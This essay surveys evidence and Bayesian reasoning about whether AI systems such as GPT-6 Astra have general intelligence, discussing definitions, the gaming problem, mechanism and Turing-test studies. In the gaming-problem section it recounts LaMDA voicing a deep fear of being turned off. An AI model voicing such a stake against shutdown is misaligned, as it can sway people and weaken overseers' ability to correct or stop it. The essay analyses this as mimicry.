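# Converging lines of evidence for general intelligence in artificial systems

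## The claim and the kinds of evidence for it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a machine that can handle many kinds of problem, unlike a chess program or a pocket calculator, which handles only one. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls that computer scientists took up the term in the late 1990s and early 2000s because they thought their field had narrowed to single tasks, with successes such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and could do nothing else. Early standards for general intelligence included physical work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines to both read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots stayed clumsy, and by Mitchell's account the common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks,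 and then to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

Some computer scientists argued as early as 2023 that generally intelligent machines already exist, and in 2026 more researchers and the heads of two large firms made the same claim. In February, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal Nature by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), argued that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" when the comparison with people is fair (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*). He left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition of artificial general intelligence,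 or AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*). He had made the same declaration earlier in the year, when he pointed to the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*).

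AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Both men lead firms that gain from the claim, and Nvidia sells the processors on which OpenAI trained Astra. Their statements drew attention to the dispute but add very little evidence.

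### Making the claim testable

General intelligence here means competence that is both broad across domains and strong within them, including on unfamiliar problems. A tester must first specify the system, the tools and help it gets, the range of tasks, the people it is compared with, and the share of tasks it must pass. The claim is then roughly that the system, set up in this way, performs at least as well as those people on at least that share of the tasks, and maintains that level on problems unlike those in its training material. If any of these details is left unspecified, two people can agree about every result and still disagree about whether the system is generally intelligent.

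Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* includes two researchers' different standards for general intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google counts only generality, whatever the level of ability. He holds that the language models of 2023 already had it, because a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of tasks. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies adopted the term, says a truly intelligent system should be able to learn without the whole internet, which current models do not do.

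In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a scale that grades how well a system performs and separately marks it as narrow or general. They rated ChatGPT "emerging AGI", meaning that it equalled or slightly beat an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. But Scientific American noted that the scale didn't specify which tasks, or how many, would make a system general. François Chollet instead defines general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define it as matching a well-educated adult across a list of cognitive abilities.

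Some critics reject the question itself. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines, because different problems call for different abilities, and these can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn fast and flexibly, and for the same reason are poor at long-term planning. *Turing cycles*, a blog reply to the Nature comment, argues more mildly that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. These objections are strong against the view that general intelligence is a single quantity inside the head. They are weaker against the definition above, which only describes a profile of performance and is compatible with many separate underlying abilities. Even so, a system can perform well in some areas and poorly in others, and someone then has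 to decide how much each area matters.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The best-known attempt to settle that weighting with mathematics is nearly twenty years old. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from psychologists and others and condensed them into one idea: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the idea into a sum:

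$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent, π, is any rule that takes the whole history of an interaction and yields the next action. The environment, μ, is a rule that takes the same history and yields the next observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but it may not be if they are biased, and an intelligent player notices this after a while and switches.

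E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each additional bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. Υ (capital upsilon) is the resulting score.

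Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to build in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. An agent that expects simple regularities first does well in the heavily weighted environments. Deep Blue scores very low because it earns a high reward in chess and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation scores higher, because it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment.

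No one can calculate Υ exactly for any real system, since K is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that the definition does not lead straightforwardly to a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting them. This objection matters for the dispute about current systems because the tasks people care about, such as running a business or diagnosing a patient, have long descriptions and so get almost no weight. Legg and Hutter conceded that they did not know how well a human would score, given how much of the brain specialises in information from the human senses.

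A common informal definition says that a generally intelligent system can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. This avoids the problems above but has others. Humans are the standard, so they meet it automatically, and a tester can start right away with a sample of tasks. But "almost all" is not quantified, "a human" could be a schoolchild or a professor, and nobody has a complete list of cognitive tasks to sample from. The two definitions can also give different results for the same system. A system trained on a lot of human writing might manage most human tasks but do badly in simple environments that resemble nothing in its training material.

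Both definitions concern what a system achieves, and Legg and Hutter explicitly placed no limits on the agent's internal workings. Someone who accepts either definition therefore cannot refute a claim of general intelligence just by describing how the system works. Such a description can still be evidence, because every test covers a finite sample of tasks, and knowing how a system produces its answers helps to predict how well it will do on other tasks.

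### Consciousness, superintelligence and economic value

In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas says that many people who now say "AGI" mean something far above human intelligence, or want to know whether the machine is conscious. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for consciousness, and two agents that act alike get the same score whether or not either feels anything. A philosopher may still hold that intelligence requires consciousness, but that claim needs a separate argument that doesn't rest on test scores.

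Superintelligence refers to how well a system performs, which can vary independently of how broad its abilities are. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but, in Musser's phrase, "barely articulate". A system can therefore have general intelligence without outdoing the best human experts.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of economic value, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* cites this definition alongside Astra's results: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows with many steps. Those figures make it hard to say that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it does in its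 launch materials. The Charter's standard also depends on factors outside the system, such as wages and the price of computing, which could make even a system with broad and strong competence too expensive to employ. A narrow system can still be worth a great deal of money.

### Models and the systems built around them

A large language model is a network of simple arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training starts from random weights. An algorithm feeds the network a huge amount of text, compares its prediction of each next token with the token that followed, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, even as people use the model.

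Almost all current language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every token, mixes in information from other tokens, transforms the result and passes it to the next layer. The top layer yields a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The numbers the layers compute make up the model's internal activity. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same. The context is the text the model can use at one time, including its own earlier output. Astra's context holds about 1.05 million tokens, according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, a Hebrew report on the launch.

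A base model is a model that has only been trained to predict the next token. It continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers turn it into a chat-tuned model by training it further on sample conversations and on ratings or automatic checks of its answers. They may then place the chat-tuned model inside a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives it tools, stores its notes and calls it repeatedly so that it can work on a task for hours.

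A result for one of these may not hold for another. The clearest case is Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. With the same weights, it scored 99.9% on a harness that lets it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, as Business Standard explains. Both scores therefore depend on the harness as well as the model. Scaffolds can also reduce a model's performance. Brockman told Stratechery that written instructions OpenAI's staff had built up for earlier models now make Astra perform worse.

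One model can also be wrongly credited with another's results. Within days of the Astra launch, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. AGI Society stressed that a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and that Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. It would be a similar mistake to treat a finding about the internal activity of a small base model, which researchers can inspect, as a finding about a commercial system with tools.

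### Six lines of evidence

A line of evidence is a body of findings that researchers obtain by one kind of method and that is open to its own kinds of error. Some lines are behavioural and rest on what a system outputs or does. Others are mechanistic and rest on how it is built and what happens inside it. Six of them dominate the debate:

- Broad performance: testers compare a system's results with people's across many subjects and kinds of task.
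- World models: researchers look inside a network for states that track an environment and can serve to predict what would happen in it.
- Similarity to the brain: neuroscientists measure how well a network's internal activity predicts recordings from people who read or hear the same words.
- Learning after training: experimenters check whether a system picks up new skills from its context, and whether anything lasts once the session is over.
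- Recurrence: theorists ask whether results of the computation feed back into the same process, as they do throughout the brain.
- Agency: evaluators test whether a system pursues goals by choosing actions in the light of their expected effects.

People who cite these findings often don't say whether they treat them as necessary conditions, sufficient conditions or indicators. A system that fails a necessary condition cannot have general intelligence, so a single clear failure is enough to rule it out. A system that meets a sufficient condition is guaranteed to have general intelligence. An indicator only makes the claim more or less probable, and other findings can outweigh it.

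Deep Blue showed that playing chess well is not sufficient for general intelligence, as some once thought it was. ARC Prize treats its own test as an indicator, warning that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. If humans have general intelligence, nothing that humans lack can be necessary for it. This is a problem for Bach's standard, because he described a system that was more compact than a human and had read far less, and no person meets that description.

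It is harder to decide whether lasting learning is a requirement for general intelligence or only an indicator of it. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery tied AGI to learning that continues after training, while Brockman called it a detail whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or in a file of notes. If change in the weights is necessary, Astra does not qualify, whatever its other scores. If it is only an indicator, its absence makes the claim less probable, but good results on unfamiliar problems can offset that.

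## How separate pieces of evidence combine

Whether good results on unfamiliar problems can make up for a lack of lasting learning depends on how strong each finding is and how far the findings overlap. The English scholar William Whewell described this kind of overlap in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840). He called it consilience, which occurs when a hypothesis drawn from one class of facts also explains another, quite different class. Newton's theory of gravity, for instance, came from the motions of the moon and planets and also explained the slow wobble of the Earth's axis.

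In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt called a result robust if people can reach it in several independent ways. In a standard example from around 1910, the physicist Jean Perrin estimated the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance using the jiggling of particles in water, radioactivity, the blue of the sky and other phenomena. The estimates were close together. Any one of the methods could have been wrong, but their errors would have had different causes and so would have been unlikely to produce the same number. Wimsatt also warned of false robustness, citing mathematical models of group selection in evolution that agreed largely because their makers had used the same simplifying assumptions.

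The evidence about AI is weaker than Perrin's, even setting aside any overlap between the lines of evidence. His methods all gave about the same number, which would have been a remarkable coincidence if molecules did not exist. The six lines of evidence about general intelligence don't measure a common quantity. At most, they can all be positive, which could easily happen by chance.

### Bayes' rule with numbers

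Bayes' rule gives the effect of a finding on a probability. Let G be the claim that some system has general intelligence, and let F be a finding about it. The odds of G are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. In terms of odds, the rule is:

$$\frac{P(G \mid F)}{P(\neg G \mid F)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)} \times \frac{P(F \mid G)}{P(F \mid \neg G)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 means the finding is no evidence either way.

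Suppose someone gives G a probability of 0.20, which is odds of 0.25, and then learns of three findings that each have a likelihood ratio of 3. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such ratios for AI.) She can multiply all three ratios only if the findings are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth of G is fixed, learning one finding doesn't change the probability of the others. If the second and third findings repeat the first, like newspapers carrying the same agency report, only one ratio counts. If they partly overlap with the first, the second and third might each multiply the odds by, say, 1.3.

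| How the findings relate | Combined ratio | Odds of G | Probability of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three independent | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 6.75 | 0.87 |
| Second and third repeat the first | 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Second and third add 1.3 each | 3 × 1.3 × 1.3 = 5.07 | 1.27 | 0.56 |
| The same, with one indicator missing | 5.07 × 0.25 = 1.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The same three positive results can therefore leave her nearly convinced or still doubtful, depending only on how far they overlap.

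The last row of the table adds an indicator that the system lacks. Suppose the probability of having this indicator is 0.9 if G is true and 0.6 if G is false. The probability of lacking it is then 0.1 if G is true and 0.4 if G is false, a ratio of 0.25, which lowers the probability of G from 0.56 to 0.24. If the system had shown the indicator, the ratio would have been 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the probability of G would have risen to 0.66. The absence changes the probability more because most systems would have the indicator whether or not G is true. In the extreme case, a system fails a necessary condition, the ratio is zero, and no other finding can make up for it.

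### When varied evidence is not stronger

According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence does, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, checked the thesis with a model in which nobody knows whether the instruments work. Each instrument gives a yes or a no. With probability r it is fully reliable and always correct. Otherwise it is no better than a random device, and gives a yes with probability a whatever the truth is. A scientist who has one yes can get a second from the same instrument or from a new one with the same r and a. The new instrument gives more support only if

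$$(1-a)(1-r) < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In the simplest case, the instrument tests the hypothesis directly. The hypothesis again starts with a probability of 0.20, r is the probability that the instrument is reliable, and a is the probability that an unreliable instrument, which responds at random, gives a positive result. If r is 0.2 and a is 0.1, the first positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.47. A second positive result raises it to 0.87 if it comes from the same instrument, but only to 0.75 if it comes from a new one. With a this low, an unreliable instrument would rarely give two positive results in a row, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument works. If r is 0.6 and a is 0.5, a second positive result gives more support when it comes from a new instrument, raising the probability to 0.80 rather than 0.64.

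Bovens and Hartmann found that when a single instrument tests different consequences of a hypothesis, a second positive result can lower the probability of the hypothesis. This happens when the instrument was doubtful to begin with, the tests are weak, and an unreliable instrument would give a positive result almost every time. The second positive result is then mostly evidence that the instrument is unreliable. A method that found signs of intelligence in every network researchers tried it on would be suspect for the same reason.

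Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objected to treating an unreliable source as a random device, because such a source may err in the same direction every time. If unreliable sources are modelled this way, a second yes from the same source about the same consequence adds nothing, which is the 0.43 row of the table. Two fully independent sources then always give stronger support than one, though exceptions reappeared once Claveau allowed for partial independence.

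Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that varied evidence can support a hypothesis less than repeated evidence does, even when sources are very probably reliable. Suppose a source has a 90% chance of being reliable and, if it isn't, is equally likely to be biased toward positive or negative reports. It reports on consequences that hold 20% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. By their formulas, two positive reports on one consequence multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 1.64, while positive reports on two different consequences multiply them by only 1.46. Two rare consequences are so unlikely to both hold that a biased source becomes the better explanation for the reports.

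Landes (2021), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argued that Claveau's counterexamples disappear under a better measure of partial independence. But Landes and Destercke, in *On the Value of Varied Evidence for Imprecise Probabilities*, found that the thesis also fails when imprecise probabilities replace exact ones. Claveau and Grenier call it an "exception-prone rule of thumb", which seems about right. For AI, their assumption that a faulty source always leans the same way is more realistic than the assumption that it reports at random, because many of the findings share one strong influence.

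### Human text as a common cause

Training on human text can influence several lines of evidence at once. A network trained on people's answers will tend to give human-like answers. Its internal activity may resemble a human reader's brain activity partly because both respond to features of the same language, such as how common a word is or what a passage is about. The network may also contain something like a map, because people write about where places are. *The Mimicry Trap* (Gilestro, 2026) cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who trained probes (small models that read information out of a network's internal activity) on language models from Meta's Llama-2 family. The probes recovered the latitude and longitude of cities, although the language models had never seen a map as such.

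One can check whether two findings are independent by imagining a system that lacks general intelligence but still gives human-like answers. Those answers make it more likely that the system's activity also resembles brain activity, because they indicate that it has absorbed a lot of human language. The two findings are therefore not conditionally independent, even if psychologists produced one and neuroscientists produced the other with different equipment. Using separate laboratories and methods protects against measurement errors, but not against a common cause inside the system.

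A small model shows how much this can matter. Let T mean that a network has thoroughly absorbed the patterns of human text. Suppose that every generally intelligent language model has T, and that a quarter of the others do too. Suppose also that each of the three findings turns up with probability 0.9 in a network with T and 0.1 in a network without it, whether or not the network is generally intelligent. The first finding then has a probability of 0.9 if G is true and 0.3 if it is false, which gives the ratio of 3 from the worked example. The second multiplies that ratio by only 1.29, and the third by 1.03. The combined ratio never exceeds 4, however many such findings there are, because they support G only by supporting T, which is four times as probable if G is true as if it is false. A starting probability of 0.20 for G therefore can't rise above 0.50 through findings of this kind.

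To get past that limit, researchers need results that a thorough grasp of human text alone would not produce. The obvious candidate is success on problems with no close counterpart in the training text.

This does not rule out that text training can produce intelligence. Gilestro suggests that a large enough system may have to develop models of the world to predict text well. If so, the training causes both general intelligence and the findings that are evidence for it. The findings would still overlap, so anyone who multiplied their likelihood ratios would be overconfident, even if the conclusion were true.

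### The gaming problem

Training on human text also makes single findings harder to interpret. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch called this the "gaming problem" in an Aeon essay about sentience, the capacity to feel (also published in YFile, 2023). They began with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient after it produced statements about a deep fear of being turned off. From a person, such statements are evidence of fear. But LaMDA was designed to produce what a person might say, and its training data contained many human descriptions of fear, along with plenty of information about which ones people find believable. It would probably have produced the same words whether or not it felt anything.

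Andrews and Birch use "gaming" to describe a system without feelings drawing on human data to mimic behaviour that persuades people it has them. The system need not intend to deceive, and the behaviour need not be verbal. Researchers at Imperial College London, for example, have built a robotic patient that makes pained faces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. An octopus that tends a wound, by contrast, has no human data to copy, so its behaviour remains good evidence of pain. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch made the same point about mice, which nobody suspects of knowing what humans find persuasive.

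In Bayesian terms, gaming raises the probability of the behaviour in systems that lack the property. Suppose a marker appears in 90% of sentient systems and 30% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 3. If training on human text raises the 30% to 80%, the ratio falls to 1.13. Andrews and Birch go further, arguing that a marker open to gaming loses all its evidential value. But the ratio would fall to 1 only if mimicry produced the behaviour as reliably as sentience does. They conclude that tests for sentience must rely on features of a system's architecture that the system can't game. They admit that those features can't yet be identified from current theories of consciousness, because the theories are based on evidence from humans.

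The problem applies only partly to intelligence. A system can produce the words of someone in pain without being in pain, but a correct proof is correct however the system produced it. If general intelligence is broad and strong competence, then doing the tasks is part of having it. Testers can still go wrong when they generalise from the tasks they set to the tasks they didn't. A person who passes a law exam can usually do much else that lawyers do, because few people could memorise enough to pass without learning some law. A model trained on the exam questions, or on thousands of similar ones, might pass and then fail at the rest of the job. Fluency, a confident tone and a tidy explanation are open to gaming in much the same way as reports of pain, because they accompany understanding in people but a system can learn them from text without the underlying competence.

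Gilestro accepts worries of this kind when they lead to checks such as new test questions and audits of the training data, but not as a reason to dismiss every result. He points out that human mathematicians also learn from problems they have seen before. He cites, for example, Feng and colleagues (2026), who ran an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think on 700 open problems from a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. The agent produced five apparently new solutions, which mathematicians verified, and the researchers searched its reasoning for signs of unacknowledged borrowing. If those solutions are as new as they seem, gaming explains them much less well than it explains how easily a model can recite a famous proof.

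### How mechanism changes the weight of behaviour

Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, now usually called the Turing test, asks whether a judge in a written conversation can tell a machine from a person. It ignores mechanism on purpose. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, thinks this was sensible in 1950, when nobody could foresee how a thinking machine might work, but that it has since become a handicap. Because the test has no place for facts about mechanism, people can bring them in selectively, forgetting them when they are impressed and remembering them when they want to resist the conclusion. He proposes to count both kinds of evidence openly. With I for the claim that a system is intelligent, B for its behaviour and M for what is known about its mechanism, he writes:

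$$P(I \mid B, M) \propto P(B, M \mid I) \times P(I)$$

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Two steps turn this into a more useful form. By the definition of conditional probability, P(B,M|I) equals P(B|I,M) × P(M|I). By Bayes' rule, P(M|I) × P(I) equals P(I|M) × P(M), and P(M) can be dropped because it is the same whether or not the system is intelligent. What remains is:

$$P(I \mid B, M) \propto P(B \mid I, M) \times P(I \mid M)$$

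The second factor, P(I|M), is the starting credence once the mechanism is known. In his prose, Gilestro includes mechanism in this prior, which is built from facts such as the architecture, the training and the results of interventions on internal states. But M also appears in the first factor. The likelihood ratio for the behaviour is P(B|I,M) divided by P(B|¬I,M), so facts about mechanism can change how strongly the behaviour counts as evidence even if they don't change the starting credence.

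Suppose an intelligent system has a 0.9 probability of passing an exam and an unintelligent one has a 0.3 probability. A pass then raises a starting credence of 0.20 that the system is intelligent to 0.43. Now suppose an audit finds the exam's questions and answers in the training data. This might leave the starting credence at 0.20, since intelligent and unintelligent systems alike could have had such data. But if it raises an unintelligent system's probability of passing to 0.85, the same pass raises the credence only to 0.21. The extreme case is a machine imagined by philosophers that looks up every reply in a giant table.

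Evidence about a system's mechanism can also strengthen the evidence from its behaviour. Gilestro cites Nanda and colleagues, who analysed a small network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. They found that it had learned a compact algorithm based on trigonometry rather than a table of memorised answers. This gives good reason to expect correct answers to sums that nobody has tried. The finding is narrow, but it shows how knowing a system's mechanism can support predictions about untested tasks from its performance on tested ones.

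Gilestro also imagines the same language model arriving as a black box in an alien probe, with no information about how it was made. He expects that many people would give it a higher prior than they give the actual model, though he accepts that the actual model's history is real evidence. The gaming problem explains at least part of the difference. Fluent English and human-like reasoning are much less surprising from a machine trained on human writing than from one made by beings who had never met people. A higher credence for the alien box may therefore just be a correct use of the likelihood ratio. But this explanation only covers behaviour that copying could produce, so a sceptic who used the model's history to discount a new and correct proof would need another argument.

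The formula is hard to apply because it requires an estimate of how often an unintelligent system with a given mechanism would behave as the tested system did. No one has a large collection of language models already sorted into intelligent and unintelligent ones to calculate that frequency from. Two careful people can therefore follow Gilestro's procedure and reach very different conclusions, though they could at least see which number they disagree about.

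### The rule that behaviour counts for nothing

Some critics give behaviour much less weight. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds that several of their arguments rely on the rule that success on a behavioural test is evidence of a cognitive ability only if there is a theoretical reason to think the ability is present, such as a feature that the ability requires. For the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, that feature is symbol grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to. For the psychologist Gary Marcus, it is a kind of structured, symbolic representation that he thinks neural networks lack. The rule is meant to guard against people's tendency to see minds in things that have none.

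Rushing writes H for the ability, E for success on the test and A for the theoretical feature, and turns the rule into four conditions:

- P(H|E) = P(H): success alone doesn't change the probability of the ability.
- P(H|E,A) > P(H|A): success raises it if the feature is present.
- P(H|¬E,¬A) < P(H|¬A): failure lowers it if the feature is absent.
- P(H|E,A) > P(H|E): after a success, learning that the feature is present raises it further.

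Each condition sounds reasonable, but together they imply that P(A|¬E) is greater than P(A|E), so failing the test makes the feature more probable than passing it does. In Rushing's example of a dustbin that can't answer questions and a student who can, the dustbin's failure to answer makes it more likely to have symbol grounding, and the student's answers make her less likely to have it.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a system with the feature has a 0.8 probability of having the ability if it passes the test and 0.6 if it fails. For a system without the feature, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. A pass raises the probability of the ability in both groups, but under the first condition it must make no difference overall. That is possible only if a pass also makes the system less likely to have the feature. For example, if the probability of the feature is 0.2 after a pass and 0.6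 after a failure, the probability of the ability is 0.4 either way.

Rushing traces the problem to a conflict between the rule and the critics' own account of what causes what. The critics think that the feature causes the ability and the ability causes the behaviour, so the behaviour should be some evidence of both. Under the rule, however, behaviour and ability are like two coin tosses that are unrelated until someone learns a third fact that depends on both. For example, if a bell rings whenever either coin lands heads, anyone who hears the bell and sees that one coin landed tails knows that the other landed heads.

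Critics could still conclude that behaviour is irrelevant if they are certain that the feature is absent and that the ability requires it. They would then give the ability a probability of zero, which no test result can change. This position is consistent, but it depends entirely on their certainty about the feature, which needs its own support from evidence about mechanism.

Rushing also considers a weaker rule, on which success raises the probability of the ability by a very small amount, ε. The probability of the ability after success then exceeds its probability after failure by ε/P(¬E), where P(¬E) is the probability of failure. If that fraction is close to zero, the absurd result returns in most cases. If it is larger, failure must be very improbable and impressive behaviour must be common, which Rushing finds hard to accept.

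This second objection is less convincing for language models. Sophisticated answers are rare among objects in general but common among systems trained on human text, as the gaming problem would lead one to expect. Suppose that 95% of such models would pass a certain test. A critic who starts with a probability of 0.20 could then consistently raise it to 0.21 after a pass and lower it to 0.01 after a failure. This supports a cautious version of the critics' view, that passing an easily gamed test is weak evidence while failing one is strong evidence. That view doesn't extend to difficult new problems, which most models would fail, so a success there would be much stronger evidence.

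Rushing, who is mainly concerned with tests for dangerous abilities such as deception, would drop both versions of the rule. He recommends weighing behaviour by the available causal theories of how a system could have produced it, weighting each theory by its probability. Surprising behaviour also changes the probabilities of the theories. Suppose two theories start out equally probable, and a system without symbolic structures has a 10% chance of passing some test under the first theory and a 60% chance under the second. If the system passes, the probability of the first theory falls from 0.50 to 0.14, and any doubt about the system's abilities that rested on that theory loses most of its support.

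## Broad performance across tasks

The claim that general intelligence has already arrived rests mostly on how well current models do across a wide range of tasks. Chen and colleagues made the fullest case of this kind in their Nature comment. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. People have general intelligence. They are the clearest example of it, just as a pocket calculator is a clear example of something without it. Nobody needs an exact threshold to recognise clear cases, and any exact threshold would be arbitrary.
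2. General intelligence consists of breadth, meaning ability in mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and of depth, meaning strong performance in each of them.
3. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every task, which no person has. Nor does it require thinking the way people do, because the human brain is only one way to build a mind.
4. People judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and the same rule should hold for machines.
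5. The best language models already do more than anyone demands of an individual person before calling that person intelligent. If individual people have general intelligence, so do the models.

Erika Johnson describes three levels of evidence for general intelligence in AI models in an article for the University of California San Diego. The lowest is the Turing-test level, which requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues don't require such discoveries for general intelligence, because few people ever make one. They argue that the best models have reached the other two levels.

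Chen and colleagues treat several objections to calling models intelligent as double standards. In response to the objection that models make things up, they note that people also have false memories and report them with confidence. In response to the objection that models have no body, they argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent even if it could only talk by radio. Chen and colleagues also reject objections about world models, autonomy and how much data models need.

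Their reply about bodies creates a problem for their own definition. Daniel Story pointed out at Daily Nous that they start from the common informal definition, which covers almost all human cognitive tasks, but later call it biased to count tasks that involve moving. They could easily fix this by leaving out motor tasks, as common definitions now do, but their claim would then cover only what a person could do through a screen and keyboard. *Turing cycles* criticizes a similar shift in their comment from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people take to mean more.

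### The three-party Turing test

The evidence for the lowest tier comes from another group at the same university. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported a public online test in which judges identified GPT-4 as human in 49.7% of games and real people as human in 66%. Their next study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), reported 54% and 67%. The judges in these games spoke to one partner at a time, so they could call every partner human.

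Jones and Bergen removed that option in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to pick the person. The researchers recruited 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that finds paid participants for research. Everyone played eight rounds, four of them as judge. Software delayed the machine's replies to imitate the time a person takes to read and type. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

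Some models received a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a 19-year-old who likes video games, writes in slang, rarely uses more than five words and doesn't pretend to know much. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human, which would be 50% if judges were guessing.

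| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 had the same weights with and without the persona, so the rise in its success rate from 36% to 73% can't reflect a difference in intelligence. The persona prompt changed the model's manner, and included instructions to seem ignorant. The judges' behaviour fits this, since they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the reasons most often associated with a correct verdict was that a witness didn't know something. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

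Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. They also argue that simple tricks can't explain a win, because in every game the machine had to seem more human than an actual person. The result shows that the imitation was very good, but it is little evidence of reasoning, which the judges rarely probed. But Chen and colleagues need the result only for a tier that consists of adequate conversation, and it is good evidence of that.

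### The expert tier in late 2026

The expert tier supports much more of the argument, and AI results in mathematics have advanced since February. Olympiad problems have known solutions and resemble those of earlier years, so they are open to the gaming problem. Unsolved problems are much less open to it, and these include the five Erdős problems for which Feng and colleagues obtained solutions and the Navier–Stokes problem, for which OpenAI has proposed a proof. If mathematicians accept that proof, it might even count toward the superhuman tier, though for an internal model and not for Astra.

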